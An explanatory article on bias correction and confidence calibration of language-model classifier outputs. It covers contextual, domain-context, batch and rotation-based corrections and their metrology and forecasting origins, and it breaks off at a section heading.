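# Bias correction and confidence calibration of model outputs

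## What are the two things called calibration?

In machine learning, "calibration" refers to two different operations on the scores a model gives its possible answers. Bias correction shifts the scores so that no answer scores higher than another before the model receives any evidence. Confidence calibration adjusts the stated probabilities so that answers given with probability p are correct a fraction p of the time. "Bias" here means a systematic shift, as in an instrument that always reads high, not social prejudice.

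A kitchen scale that reads 20 g when empty makes every ingredient appear 20 g too heavy, and pressing the zero button fixes this. A weather forecaster might say "90%" on many days, sometimes for rain and sometimes for dry weather, but be right on only 70% of them. These forecasts don't lean towards rain or dry weather, so shifting them all in one direction wouldn't fix them. Shifting them towards "dry" would make the rain forecasts less confident but the dry ones even more overconfident. The forecaster needs to draw less certainty from the evidence.

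### From scores to probabilities

A classifier is a program that picks one answer from a fixed list, such as "rain" or "no rain". Internally it gives each answer a raw score, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one:

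$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{z_j}}$$

Here z_i is the score of answer i, and k is the number of answers. For example, scores of 3.0 for "Positive" and 1.614 for "Negative" become probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change them.

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). A probability of 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1, so its log-odds is the logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and 0.2 has log-odds of −1.386. With two answers, the log-odds equals the difference between their scores, because the softmax total cancels in the ratio of the two probabilities. For example, scores of 3.0 and 1.614 differ by 1.386, so the first answer has a probability of 0.8.

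Corrections are simplest on the log-odds scale, because adding a constant to one score (an offset) shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every input. The change in probability depends on the starting probability. For example, an offset of 1.386 raises 50% to 80%, but raises 80% only to 94%.

A language model does the same thing with a much longer list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Softmax gives each token a probability of coming next. To use the model as a classifier, people look only at the tokens that name the answers and rescale their probabilities to add up to one.

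People often teach a language model a task by in-context learning, which means putting a few worked examples in the prompt without retraining the model. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. The prompt contains two film reviews with their labels, "Subpar acting" (Negative) and "Beautiful film" (Positive), then a third review, "Amazing.", with the label left blank. The prediction is whichever label word has the higher probability of coming next.

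### A footnote about weighing scales

In-context learning turned out to be unstable. Zhao and colleagues found that reordering the examples in the prompt could move the accuracy of a small version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, from 54.3% to 93.4% on film reviews. They traced the instability to response bias, a preference for certain answers regardless of the input. The model favoured labels that appeared often or near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training text.

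Usually, the best cut-off simply shifted. With one prompt, the model often gave "Positive" a high probability, so the normal 50% cut-off produced many false positives. A 68% cut-off would have sorted 94% of the reviews correctly. The model could therefore tell good reviews from bad ones well enough, and the error was in the cut-off. On the log-odds scale, the best cut-off had moved from zero to about 0.75.

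Zhao and colleagues measured such a shift without labelled data by replacing the review with the string "N/A", a neutral input that should favour no answer. In the two-example prompt above, "N/A" should score 50% Positive, but it scored 61.8%. They called their method for cancelling the measured shift contextual calibration.

Zhao and colleagues explain the word "calibration" in a footnote that compares GPT-3 to voltage meters and weighing scales. Those devices can also be biased, so their users scale or zero the outputs before relying on them. The researchers wanted a similar procedure for language models, a goal they called "distinct from statistical calibration", by which they meant matching a model's confidence to its accuracy.

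Zhao and colleagues noted the distinction in 2021, but only in small print, and their main text makes it easy to miss. They start from a formula that multiplies the probabilities by a matrix, adds a vector and applies softmax, and they credit it to Platt and to Guo and colleagues, who worked on confidence calibration. The two operations share much of their mathematics, which is probably one reason they share a name.

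### What metrologists mean by the word

The analogy is with instruments, so it helps to know what calibration means in metrology, the science of measurement. The field has an agreed dictionary, known as the VIM. OIML, the intergovernmental body for legal metrology, publishes the third edition as the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012).

Calibration in the VIM has two steps. The first establishes how an instrument's readings relate to the known values of measurement standards, including the uncertainties of both. The second uses that relation to convert later readings into measurement results. Calibrating a kitchen scale, for example, means weighing a series of standard weights, recording the reading for each, and using that record to interpret later readings, without having to adjust the scale.

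Adjustment is a separate operation from calibration. It changes the instrument so that it gives the prescribed readings. JCGM's *adjustment of a measuring system*, the entry from the joint committee that maintains the VIM, lists zero adjustment, offset adjustment and span (or gain) adjustment among its types. JCGM's *zero adjustment of a measuring system* covers making the instrument read zero when the quantity being measured is zero, as when a scale's pan is empty. According to notes in the adjustment entry, adjustment should not be confused with calibration, and an adjusted system must usually be recalibrated.

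Suppose a scale shows 20 g plus 1.1 times the true mass, so a 1,000 g weight reads 1,120 g. After zeroing, the empty pan correctly reads 0 g, but the weight still reads 1,100 g. The scale still needs recalibration, and the remaining 10% error can only be detected with a known weight.

| Metrologists' term | On a kitchen scale | Nearest counterpart in a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero adjustment | Make the empty pan read 0 g | Shift the scores so that a neutral input favours no answer |
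| Span adjustment | Make a 1,000 g weight read 1,000 g once the zero is right | Multiply all log-odds by a factor (a slope), making predictions more or less extreme |
| Calibration | Record readings against standard weights, then convert later readings | Compare stated probabilities with outcomes, then convert later probabilities |

In this vocabulary, what Zhao and colleagues call calibration is closest to zero adjustment, though the match is imperfect. Contextual calibration corrects the readings and leaves the model itself unchanged, and OIML notes that a calibration may in some cases consist of an additive or multiplicative correction of the reading. But calibration in the metrologists' sense needs standards, meaning cases with known true values, and a single neutral input provides only one point on the scale and no true answers.

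The analogy is also imperfect because an empty pan holds nothing, while the idea that "N/A" favours no answer is an assumption that may fail for some tasks.

Confidence calibration fits the VIM definition much better. The known outcomes correspond to the standard weights, and the observed relation between stated probability and frequency converts the next forecast.

Metrologists will probably keep calibration separate from adjustment. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, which went to a vote in April 2026, still has separate entries for adjustment, zero adjustment and calibration. It also has a new chapter on nominal properties, such as colour or blood group, which have a kind but no amount. That chapter includes an entry for "examination calibration". A classifier's answers are mostly nominal, so the new chapter may be more useful to machine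 learning than the old ones.

Metrologists have noticed the gap between the two fields. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), a workshop on artificial intelligence in November 2025 ended with a call for terminology that both communities recognise.

### The weather forecasters' sense

The statistical meaning grew out of checking weather forecasts. Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a fair way to grade forecasters who gave probabilities of rain. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposes a score, and it also groups a series of 85 forecasts by stated probability and compares each group with how often it rained. The comparison suggested that the forecaster should "modify or adjust his scale". This is confidence calibration, although the paper does not use the word "calibration".

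In Brier's example, it rained on 3 days out of 10. An answer's base rate is the share of cases in which it is true, so the base rate of rain here is 0.3. Brier also worked out that a forecaster with no skill at telling which days are more likely to be rainy gets the best score by forecasting a 0.3 probability of rain every day.

The two kinds of calibration can require different outputs for a neutral input. With no evidence, a forecaster calibrated in the statistical sense should give the base rate, while a model corrected by Zhao and colleagues' method should give 50%. The two outputs match on the film reviews, because that dataset has about as many positive reviews as negative ones, but they differ wherever one answer is more common than the other.

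Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, it rains in the long run on 30% of the days to which the forecaster assigned a 30% chance of rain. Plotting the observed proportion against the stated probability gives the forecaster's "empirical calibration curve", which follows the diagonal when calibration is perfect. Dawid mentions "reliability" as another name for calibration.

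*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) also used the word for the relation between subjective probabilities and long-run frequencies. Both papers were mainly about a puzzle in probability theory. Forecasters who obey the laws of probability, and who learn each outcome before making the next forecast, must expect to be well calibrated, even if their past forecasts have matched the weather badly. Dawid thought this was a problem for the theory, because real forecasters are rarely so reliable and know that they aren't.

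Dawid remarks that good calibration is a modest achievement, and this matters for models. A forecaster who gives the long-term frequency of rain as the chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but never distinguishes a wet day from a dry one.

The other is a suggestion, which Dawid credits to a 1958 paper by Cox, that people should transform a poorly calibrated forecaster's probabilities "before use". If it rains on only 20% of the days given a 30% chance, a listener who hears "30%" should perhaps think "20%". Nearly forty years after Dawid's paper, *Calibrate Before Use* used the same two words in its title to refer to bias correction.

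### One word for both aims

Most later work on in-context learning also calls bias correction "calibration", but without the footnote. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) introduced "domain-context calibration", which replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) uses "calibration" throughout to mean countering a model's prior tendency to predict some classes over others. "Leave-one-out calibration", from *Beyond Performance* (2024), estimates the same kind of tendency from the examples in the prompt.

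In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) distinguish their work on uncertainty from that of Zhao and colleagues and several successors, who use the same term, "calibration", for work on accuracy.

In their measurements, adding one example to the prompt of LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta, raised its accuracy on film reviews from 60.7% to 93.0%. It also raised the model's expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.083 to 0.163, so the model's stated probabilities became a worse guide to how often it was right.

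Surveys can make the two meanings even harder to tell apart. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) defines calibration as the match between predicted probability and the true chance of being correct. It then presents contextual, domain-context and batch calibration as ways of calibrating language models, without noting that they have a different aim. The grouping has some basis, because a model that leans towards "Positive" will often state wrong probabilities too, so removing the lean can improve calibration in both senses. But the definition would lead readers to expect evidence about confidence, and the papers that introduced these methods mostly reported accuracy.

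Two papers from 2026 are somewhat more careful with the term. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) accurately calls its method "response bias correction", but still describes it as "calibration-based" and estimates the correction on what it calls a calibration set.

*TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for finding the causes of faults in computer systems, applies contextual and batch calibration to a model with very lopsided predictions. It uses the share of cases that the model labels positive as its diagnostic, and warns that this share does not measure probabilistic calibration.

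## How is a model's preference for certain answers measured and removed?

To remove a response bias, a user needs an estimate of how strongly the model favors each answer before it reads the input. Several features of a prompt can cause the bias, and an estimate that accounts for one can miss another.

### Where the preference comes from

In the 2021 experiments by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-3's accuracy on film reviews depended heavily on the order of the examples in the prompt, even when there were only two. With one prompt that put a negative review before a positive one, the small version of GPT-3 got 88.5% of the test reviews right. With the two examples swapped, it got 51.3%, about the same as random guessing.

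Part of a model's preference for certain answers comes from the mix of labels in the prompt. GPT-3 favoured whichever label appeared most often, which Zhao and colleagues call majority label bias. With only one example, the model often just repeated that example's label. On DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia texts in 14 equally common categories, going from no examples to one lowered the small model's accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%. The model also repeated answers from the prompt when completing facts, such as where a person was born. In that task, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four in the prompt, although repeating was right only 24.7% of the time.

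Examples near the end of a prompt influence the model's answer more than earlier ones. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by one negative review, the model labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews "Negative", so this recency bias can outweigh the influence of the more common label.

GPT-3 showed common token bias, a tendency to predict words that were frequent in its training text, regardless of the examples. On DBPedia, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the 14 category names, the correlation between a name's frequency on the web and how often the model predicted it was 0.67.

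Newer models still have these problems, though usually in a milder form. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked ten large models to rate film reviews on a five-point scale, with 25 examples in the prompt. Reordering the examples changed 10% of the ratings for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the least affected model, and 33% for Llama 4 Maverick, the most affected. Reversing the scale, so that 1 meant "very positive" instead of "very negative", changed between 8.5% and 19.5%. Some of these changes may reflect random variation rather than a consistent preference. When the models sampled their answers at random, as they do in most products, only six of the ten changed significantly more ratings when the scale was reversed than when the same prompt was rerun.

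Unbalanced examples in a prompt can also bias a model more in one direction than the other. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, studied a language model that grades other models' answers to questions about videos. They kept the answers fixed and varied only the four examples given to the grader. With three "Yes" examples and one "No", Llama 3.1 8B accepted 86% of the answers, while human graders accepted 56.5%. With one "Yes" and three "No", it accepted 58%, so the opposite imbalance had almost no effect. They attribute this to the grader's existing tendency to accept answers, which the "No" examples must first cancel. The evidence is thin because they tested only one "Yes"-heavy set of examples, which also had a different mix of question types. But the same pattern appeared in a second dataset, and balancing the examples takes no extra work.

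### Letters, positions and wordings

Multiple-choice questions add another source of bias, because each option has a letter and a place in the list. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved the right answer to the same place in every question of a general knowledge test. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% on the original test, 68.2% when the right answer was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D.

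A model that favours "A" might favour the letter or the first place in the list. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues measured how much the accuracy of GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, varied depending on which letter was correct. The standard deviation across letters was 5.5 points. It was still 5.1 when they shuffled the letters, so that "B" could label an option anywhere in the list. It fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option. So the letter caused most of the bias in this model. In other models, including LLaMA-30B, a clear position bias remained without the letters. Telling GPT-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them fairly didn't help.

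Removing the letters usually lowers accuracy, so it isn't a good fix. One likely reason is that researchers then have to compare the probabilities of whole answer texts, and those probabilities depend on wording. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of what a person should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option listed, but a language model spreads its probability over every possible string, and much of it goes to "Bathtub", which isn't listed. Different wordings of a right answer split the probability, so a rare wording can score lower than a wrong answer. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 picks "USA" over "Canada", but it picks "Canada" over "U.S. of A."

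### Contextual calibration, step by step

Zhao and colleagues' method runs the model one extra time per prompt, with "N/A" in place of the input. The resulting probabilities are the neutral scores, r. When the prompt contains the two film reviews from the previous section, the neutral scores are 0.618 for "Positive" and 0.382 for "Negative".

For each real input, the user then divides every answer's probability by its neutral score. Suppose the model scores a review 58% Positive and 42% Negative:

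$$\frac{0.58}{0.618} = 0.939, \qquad \frac{0.42}{0.382} = 1.099$$

"Negative" now has the larger number, so the answer flips. Dividing both numbers by their sum, so they add up to one again, gives 46% Positive. The reasoning is that the model gives "Positive" a lower probability with the review (58%) than without one, so the review must have counted against "Positive".

On the log-odds scale, this correction subtracts the neutral score's 0.48 (61.8%) from the review's 0.32, which leaves −0.16, or 46%. The same amount is subtracted for every review, so the cut-off moves from 50% to 61.8%. Unlike the 68% cut-off in the previous section, this one can be found without labelled reviews.

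The method helped most where the uncorrected model did badly. The table gives average accuracy over five random choices of examples.

| Task | GPT-3 size (parameters) | Examples in prompt | Uncorrected | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News topics (AG News) | 175 billion | 4 | 61.0% | 85.9% |
| Encyclopedia categories (DBPedia) | 175 billion | 0 | 22.0% | 59.7% |
| Question types (TREC) | 175 billion | 8 | 45.6% | 66.9% |
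| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2.7 billion | 8 | 54.0% | 82.0% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 175 billion | 8 | 95.6% | 95.3% |
| Does one text imply another? (RTE) | 175 billion | 8 | 66.2% | 65.5% |

Contextual calibration also made the choice of examples matter less. On the news topics, the standard deviation across the five choices fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. Zhao and colleagues then used labelled news articles to search for the best set of divisors, and contextual calibration came close to that without any labels.

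How well the correction works depends on the neutral input, and the best one isn't obvious. On film reviews with one example in the prompt, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 74.2% with "N/A" as the neutral input, 69.1% with the word "the" and 79.3% with a string of random letters. Zhao and colleagues chose to average the scores for "N/A", an empty string and a mask placeholder, which gave 79.0%.

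### One ranking, two confidences

Zhao and colleagues use the corrected numbers only to pick the top answer. This hides an ambiguity, because their formula doesn't give the same probabilities as the plain division above. The formula is

$$\mathbf{q} = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{b})$$

where **p** holds the model's probabilities, **W** is a diagonal matrix that divides each of them by its neutral score, and **b** is zero. Take a review that the model scores 95% Positive. The divisions give 1.537 for "Positive" and 0.131 for "Negative". Rescaling these to add up to one gives 92% Positive, but putting them through softmax gives 80%.

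Both versions always rank the answers in the same order, so accuracy is identical. But the softmax version gives strange probabilities. Softmax normally takes raw scores, which can be any size, whereas a probability divided by 0.618 can never exceed 1.618. With this prompt, even a review that the model scored 100% Positive would come out at 83%. The formula would lower confidence even in a model with no preference. If the neutral scores were 50% each, 95% would become 86%. Zhao and colleagues explain in a footnote that this kind of transformation usually acts on raw scores, but OpenAI's interface gave them only probabilities.

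Dividing and rescaling is therefore the better choice for anyone who wants to use the corrected numbers as probabilities, because it is the only version that simply shifts the log-odds by a constant. This correction alone does not establish that 92% is the right confidence.

### Scoring an answer against its own wording

Most of the later methods keep the division and change the baseline. They choose the answer with the largest value of

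$$\log p_i - \log r_i$$

and differ in how they get r, the model's lean towards answer i.

Holtzman and colleagues wanted a baseline for options of any wording, which may be different for every question. They measure how likely each option is after a short, uninformative piece of the prompt, and compare that with its probability after the full question:

$$\mathrm{PMI}_{\mathrm{DC}} = \log \frac{P(\text{option} \mid \text{question})}{P(\text{option} \mid \text{short prompt})}$$

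The name stands for domain conditional pointwise mutual information. The ratio measures how much the question raises the probability of the option. A rare wording lowers both the numerator and the denominator, so it no longer puts an option at a disadvantage. In one example from the paper, the prompt is "The bar closed because" and the options are "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 gives the first option the higher probability, but dividing by the probability of each option after the single word "because" gives the second option the higher score.

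With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. It did better than contextual calibration on all five datasets with published results for that method when used with the 2.7-billion-parameter model, and on four of the five with the largest. But on the easier questions of another science test, it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%.

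Holtzman and colleagues attribute the gains to removing the competition between wordings, and tested this by reversing the cause-and-effect questions. The model rates how likely "the bar closed" is after "It was 3 AM so" and after "It was crowded so". The scored text is the same for both options, so neither has an advantage in wording. If competition between wordings was the main problem, plain probabilities should do better on the reversed questions. They did better for only four of the eight models, and the largest GPT-3's accuracy fell slightly, from 85.2% to 83.6%. The scoring rule clearly helps on many datasets, but this test is weak evidence that it helps by removing that competition.

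Differences in label length also bias a model's answers. A language model's probability for a label of several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, so each extra token lowers it. The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean, the nth root of the product for a label of n tokens. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, found that this creates a new bias towards labels with predictable endings.

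Suppose a model reading a football report gives "Sports" a probability of 0.05. It gives the three tokens of "Business & Finance" probabilities of 0.02, 0.9 and 0.95, because the rest is nearly certain once "Business" is there. The product is 0.017, but the geometric mean is 0.26, five times the score of "Sports". Their method, normalised contextual calibration, also takes the geometric mean for a neutral input and divides by it:

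$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)^{1/n}}{P(y \mid \text{neutral})^{1/n}}$$

Suppose a model gives "Sports" 0.05 and "Business & Finance" 0.26 for the actual input, but 0.02 and 0.26 for a neutral input. Dividing each answer's first value by its second gives scores of 2.5 and 1, so the corrected answer is "Sports". With a single neutral input, the logarithm of this score is a mutual information score divided by the number of tokens.

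Across eight datasets, the method raised Llama 3.1 8B's average macro-F1, an accuracy measure out of 100 that counts every class equally, from 54.2 to 63.5. The largest gains were on tasks with many long labels. On Banking77, which sorts customers' messages to a bank into 77 types, the score rose from 37.8 to 59.5. Taking the root is essential, since dividing the raw products by their neutral values gave an average of only 15.4. On two tasks with few, simple labels, the method did worse than no correction.

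### Baselines from the task's own texts

Giving a model "N/A" as input shows which answer it prefers when there is nothing to read, but that preference can depend on the kind of text. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on detecting hate speech in tweets. Given random English words, the model favoured neither answer. Given random words from the tweets, it gave "hate" 95% and "neutral" 5%. The dataset has nearly as many neutral tweets as hateful ones, so the base rate doesn't justify the 95%. The model had learned to associate the vocabulary of such tweets with hate, regardless of who was using it or why.

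Fei and colleagues call this domain-label bias. To measure it, they take the gap between each answer's score on random English words and its score on random words from the task, add up the gaps, and halve the total. The bias is about 0.45 in the hate speech example. On datasets where the bias was large, GPT-J rarely did better than guessing, and contextual calibration with "N/A" didn't help.

Their remedy, domain-context calibration, takes the baseline from random strings of the task's own words:

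$$r_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} P(i \mid \text{random text}_m)$$

They use 20 such strings, each as long as an average input. Shuffled words keep the vocabulary of the task but lose most of the meaning. Over three tweet tasks with eight examples in the prompt, GPT-3's average macro-F1 was 47.4 without correction, 49.8 with contextual calibration and 61.8 with the new baseline. Part of the improvement comes from dropping "N/A", which itself biased GPT-J's predictions on sentiment tasks. Replacing it with even a single random English word helped on average.

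Batch calibration does without artificial inputs. Zhou and colleagues take the model's average output over a batch of N real, unlabelled inputs as the baseline:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_i(x_n)$$

Suppose the model scores four reviews 95%, 90%, 70% and 45% Positive. The cut-off moves to their average, 75%, so the first two reviews count as positive and the other two as negative. Zhou and colleagues describe averaging on the logarithmic scale, which would put the cut-off at 81% here. Both versions assume that an unbiased model would favour no answer on average over the batch, which fails if most of the reviews really are positive.

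Batch calibration needs almost no extra computation because the model has to score the inputs anyway. About 10 inputs are enough for a good estimate, and the average score can be updated as more arrive. On 13 tasks, with one example of each class in the prompt, the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 averaged 66.2% without correction, 62.4% with contextual calibration, 65.0% with domain-context calibration and 74.4% with batch calibration. Many of these tasks ask about the relation between two texts, and replacing both texts with "N/A" makes a poor neutral input.

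### Removing only part of the lean

Any of these baselines can be wrong, so it may be safer to apply only part of the correction. A strength α multiplies the offset:

$$\log p_i - \alpha \log r_i$$

Setting α = 0 changes nothing, and α = 1 removes all of the measured bias. In the earlier example, where "N/A" scores 61.8% Positive, a review that scores 58% Positive drops to 46% at α = 1 and 49% at α = 0.75, which flips the answer. At α = 0.5 it drops only to 52%, so the answer stays Positive.

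Choosing α is difficult because it takes labelled data. Zhou and colleagues tried a range of values on a labelled set, some outside 0 to 1, and the best ones raised the average accuracy of batch calibration only from 74.3% to 75.3%. *AnyJev Technical Report* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads decisions directly from an open model's next-token probabilities. The tool uses a fixed α of 0.75, chosen by testing 230 combinations of model and question against known answers. Users therefore don't need their own labels, as long as their task resembles those tested.

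Bhatt and Ivanova suggest using bias correction as a diagnostic too. If accuracy rises once the model's preference for certain answers is removed, its original answers understated its ability. If accuracy stays the same, the preference probably wasn't what limited it.

### Rotating the options

Position bias allows a different approach, because the user controls the order of the options and can try several orders. If each option appears equally often in every position, the advantages of the positions should cancel out, and under one assumption they cancel exactly.

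Assume that the model's score for option i in position j is a sum, c_i + b_j. The first part depends only on the option and the second only on the position. Take a list of K options and rotate it one step at a time, moving the last option to the front, until every option has been in every position once. In rotation t, softmax gives option i the log-probability

$$\log q_t(i) = c_i + b_{j(t,i)} - \log Z_t$$

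where j(t,i) is the option's position in that rotation and Z_t is the total by which softmax divides. The average over all K rotations is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} \log q_t(i) = c_i + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} b_j - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} \log Z_t$$

The middle term is the same for every option because each option's average includes every b_j exactly once. The last term doesn't depend on the option either. Adding the same number to all scores doesn't change softmax's output, so applying softmax to these averages gives the same probabilities as applying it to the c_i alone.

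Averaging probabilities doesn't work as well as averaging log-odds. Suppose there are two options and the model would give the first 62% without position bias, which is a log-odds of 0.5. If being listed first adds 3 to an option's log-odds and being listed second subtracts 3, the model gives this option 97% in one order and 8% in the other. Averaging the log-odds gives 0.5, or 62% again, but averaging the probabilities gives 52%. With three or more options, averaging probabilities can even change which option wins. Zheng and colleagues averaged probabilities over rotations and noticed that the predictions became much less confident, which fits this arithmetic.

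In the AnyJev tests, Zhang and colleagues averaged log-probabilities and then checked how often the answer changed when they reversed the order of the options. The figures are averages over eleven open models for the 20-option tasks and eight for the two-option task.

| Task | Options | Answers changed by reversal, single order | Answers changed by reversal, after averaging | Accuracy, single order | Accuracy, after averaging |
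| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank customers' requests | 20 | 32.8% | 13.8% | 66.5% | 73.7% |
| Newsgroup topics | 20 | 33.4% | 18.3% | 60.9% | 66.8% |
| Detecting prompt injections | 2 | 18.0% | 0.0% | 72.0% | 73.3% |

The method guarantees the zero in the last row, so it isn't evidence for the theory. Two options have only two orders, and averaging uses both, so reversing the list produces the same pair of prompts. With 20 options, reversing the list produces 20 new prompts, in which each option's neighbours have swapped sides. If the scores were sums of an option part and a position part, reversing the list wouldn't matter, and the first two rows would also show zeros. They show 13.8% and 18.3%, so the assumption is only an approximation.

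The model reads the options together, so its score for one depends on which others came before it. Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this by blocking the model's access to the other options while it processed each one. On an 18-option task, accuracy fell to 4.2%, below the 5.6% expected from guessing, while the rotation average scored 63.3%. Apparently, the model has to compare the options to answer well. Zhang and colleagues also point out that sorting the options alphabetically before rotating them would remove the remaining dependence on the user's order, though they didn't test this. Sorting would make the answers consistent, but it wouldn't remove any bias produced by the alphabetical order itself.

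The gains in accuracy come from avoiding bad orders. In four combinations of model and task, averaging across rotations scored 3.5 to 9.3 points above the worst single rotation, and either matched the best or scored 0.3 to 2.3 points below it. Averaging is still the better choice for a user who doesn't know which order is best.

The main drawback is the amount of computation, since 20 options require 20 runs of the model for every input. Zhang and colleagues stop early when the leading option is far enough ahead. On one 18-option task, this took 10.6 rotations on average, with an upper bound of 0.8% on the share of answers that differed from those obtained by averaging all rotations.

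Zheng and colleagues found a cheaper way, which they call PriDe. They take the same log-probabilities but average them by letter instead of by option. Every option has then appeared once under each letter, so the contents of the options cancel and the model's lean towards the letter remains:

$$r_i = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} \log P_t(\text{letter}_i)\right)$$

They measure this preference on a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and divide it out of the predictions for the rest, which then need only one run each. The estimates were stable whether they used 2% or 20% of the questions, and they transferred fairly well between subjects. However, Wang and colleagues found that in rating tasks, neither PriDe nor contextual calibration made models less sensitive to label order.

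## When does removing the preference make answers worse?

Every correction in the previous section subtracts an estimate of the model's preference from its scores. If the estimate is wrong, the subtraction leaves the model with a new preference. If the scores are unrelated to the right answers, even a perfect estimate won't help.

### Neutral inputs that aren't neutral

In the QNLI task, the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Zhou and colleagues found that contextual calibration, which divides the model's scores by its scores for a neutral input such as "N/A", lowered the smallest PaLM 2 model's accuracy on this task from 81.2% to 56.9%, where guessing would get about 50%. The neutral prompt had "N/A" as both the question and the sentence. They suspect that the model treated the identical strings as a match, so its scores favoured "yes" for a reason that doesn't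 apply to real questions. But the same correction raised the largest PaLM 2 model's accuracy from 64.7% to 69.7%.

Bhatt and Ivanova compared contextual calibration with their own method, RBCorr, which uses real questions with known answers. RBCorr takes about 100 questions, with each answer correct equally often, and averages the log-probability that the model gives each answer. It then subtracts these averages from the scores on all other questions:

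$$\text{score}_i(x) = \log p_i(x) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_i(x_n)$$

This is batch calibration on the logarithmic scale, except that the labels guarantee a balanced batch. Bhatt and Ivanova tried sets of 20 to 1,000 questions and found that using more than 100 helped little.

The experiments used 12 open models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama 3.1 families. There was a smaller and a larger model from each family, both in a base version (trained only to predict text) and an instruction-tuned version. The ten datasets included yes-no questions, questions about whether one sentence implies another, and MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions.

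To measure bias, they used the total variation distance between the model's answers and the right ones:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |M_i - G_i|$$

M_i is the share of questions to which the model gives answer i, and G_i is the share for which i is right. The bias is 0 when the shares match. If "Yes" is right for half of a set of yes-or-no questions but the model gives the same answer to 91% of them, the bias is 0.41.

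The models tended towards "No" on the yes-no questions and towards "neutral" on the implication questions. Larger and instruction-tuned models were usually less biased. The table shows the results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, with two examples in the prompt.

| Questions | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, contextual calibration | Accuracy, RBCorr | Bias, uncorrected | Bias, contextual calibration | Bias, RBCorr |
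| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading comprehension, yes-no (bAbI) | 59.0% | 70.8% | 87.9% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Does one sentence imply another? (SNLI) | 49.0% | 60.7% | 54.4% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Humanities (MMLU) | 52.5% | 42.5% | 51.8% | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Social sciences (MMLU) | 69.7% | 55.7% | 69.4% | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Science and engineering (MMLU) | 52.1% | 41.6% | 52.3% | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
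| Other subjects (MMLU) | 68.3% | 58.8% | 68.0% | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.07 |

RBCorr gained 28.9 points on bAbI, while contextual calibration lost between 9.5 and 14.0 points on the exam questions. The instruction-tuned version lost only 0.3 to 1.7 points. The model had little preference to remove, and contextual calibration made the bias much worse. With four equally common answers, a bias of 0.53 after calibration means the model gave one letter 78% of the time. This may have happened because a letter such as "B" means nothing until it is attached to an option, so the letter a model picks for an empty question may have little to do with its preference on real ones.

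Lower bias doesn't always bring higher accuracy. On SNLI, contextual calibration gained more than twice as many accuracy points as RBCorr while removing much less of the bias.

If an evaluator knows that the correct answers are about equally common, they can detect a bad neutral input by comparing how often the model gives each answer before and after the correction. *TriCalRAG* includes such a test on system logs, half of which contained faults. It covers 24 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, and counts a combination as lopsided if the model reported faults in fewer than 15% or more than 85% of cases. Before the correction, 11 combinations were lopsided. Contextual calibration fixed three of them but made two others lopsided, leaving 10.

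Reversing the label order is another check that needs no labelled data. When Wang and colleagues applied contextual calibration to Qwen3-8B, the share of answers that changed under reversal rose by 3.3 points, and accuracy fell by 2.9 points.

### Offsets that don't carry over

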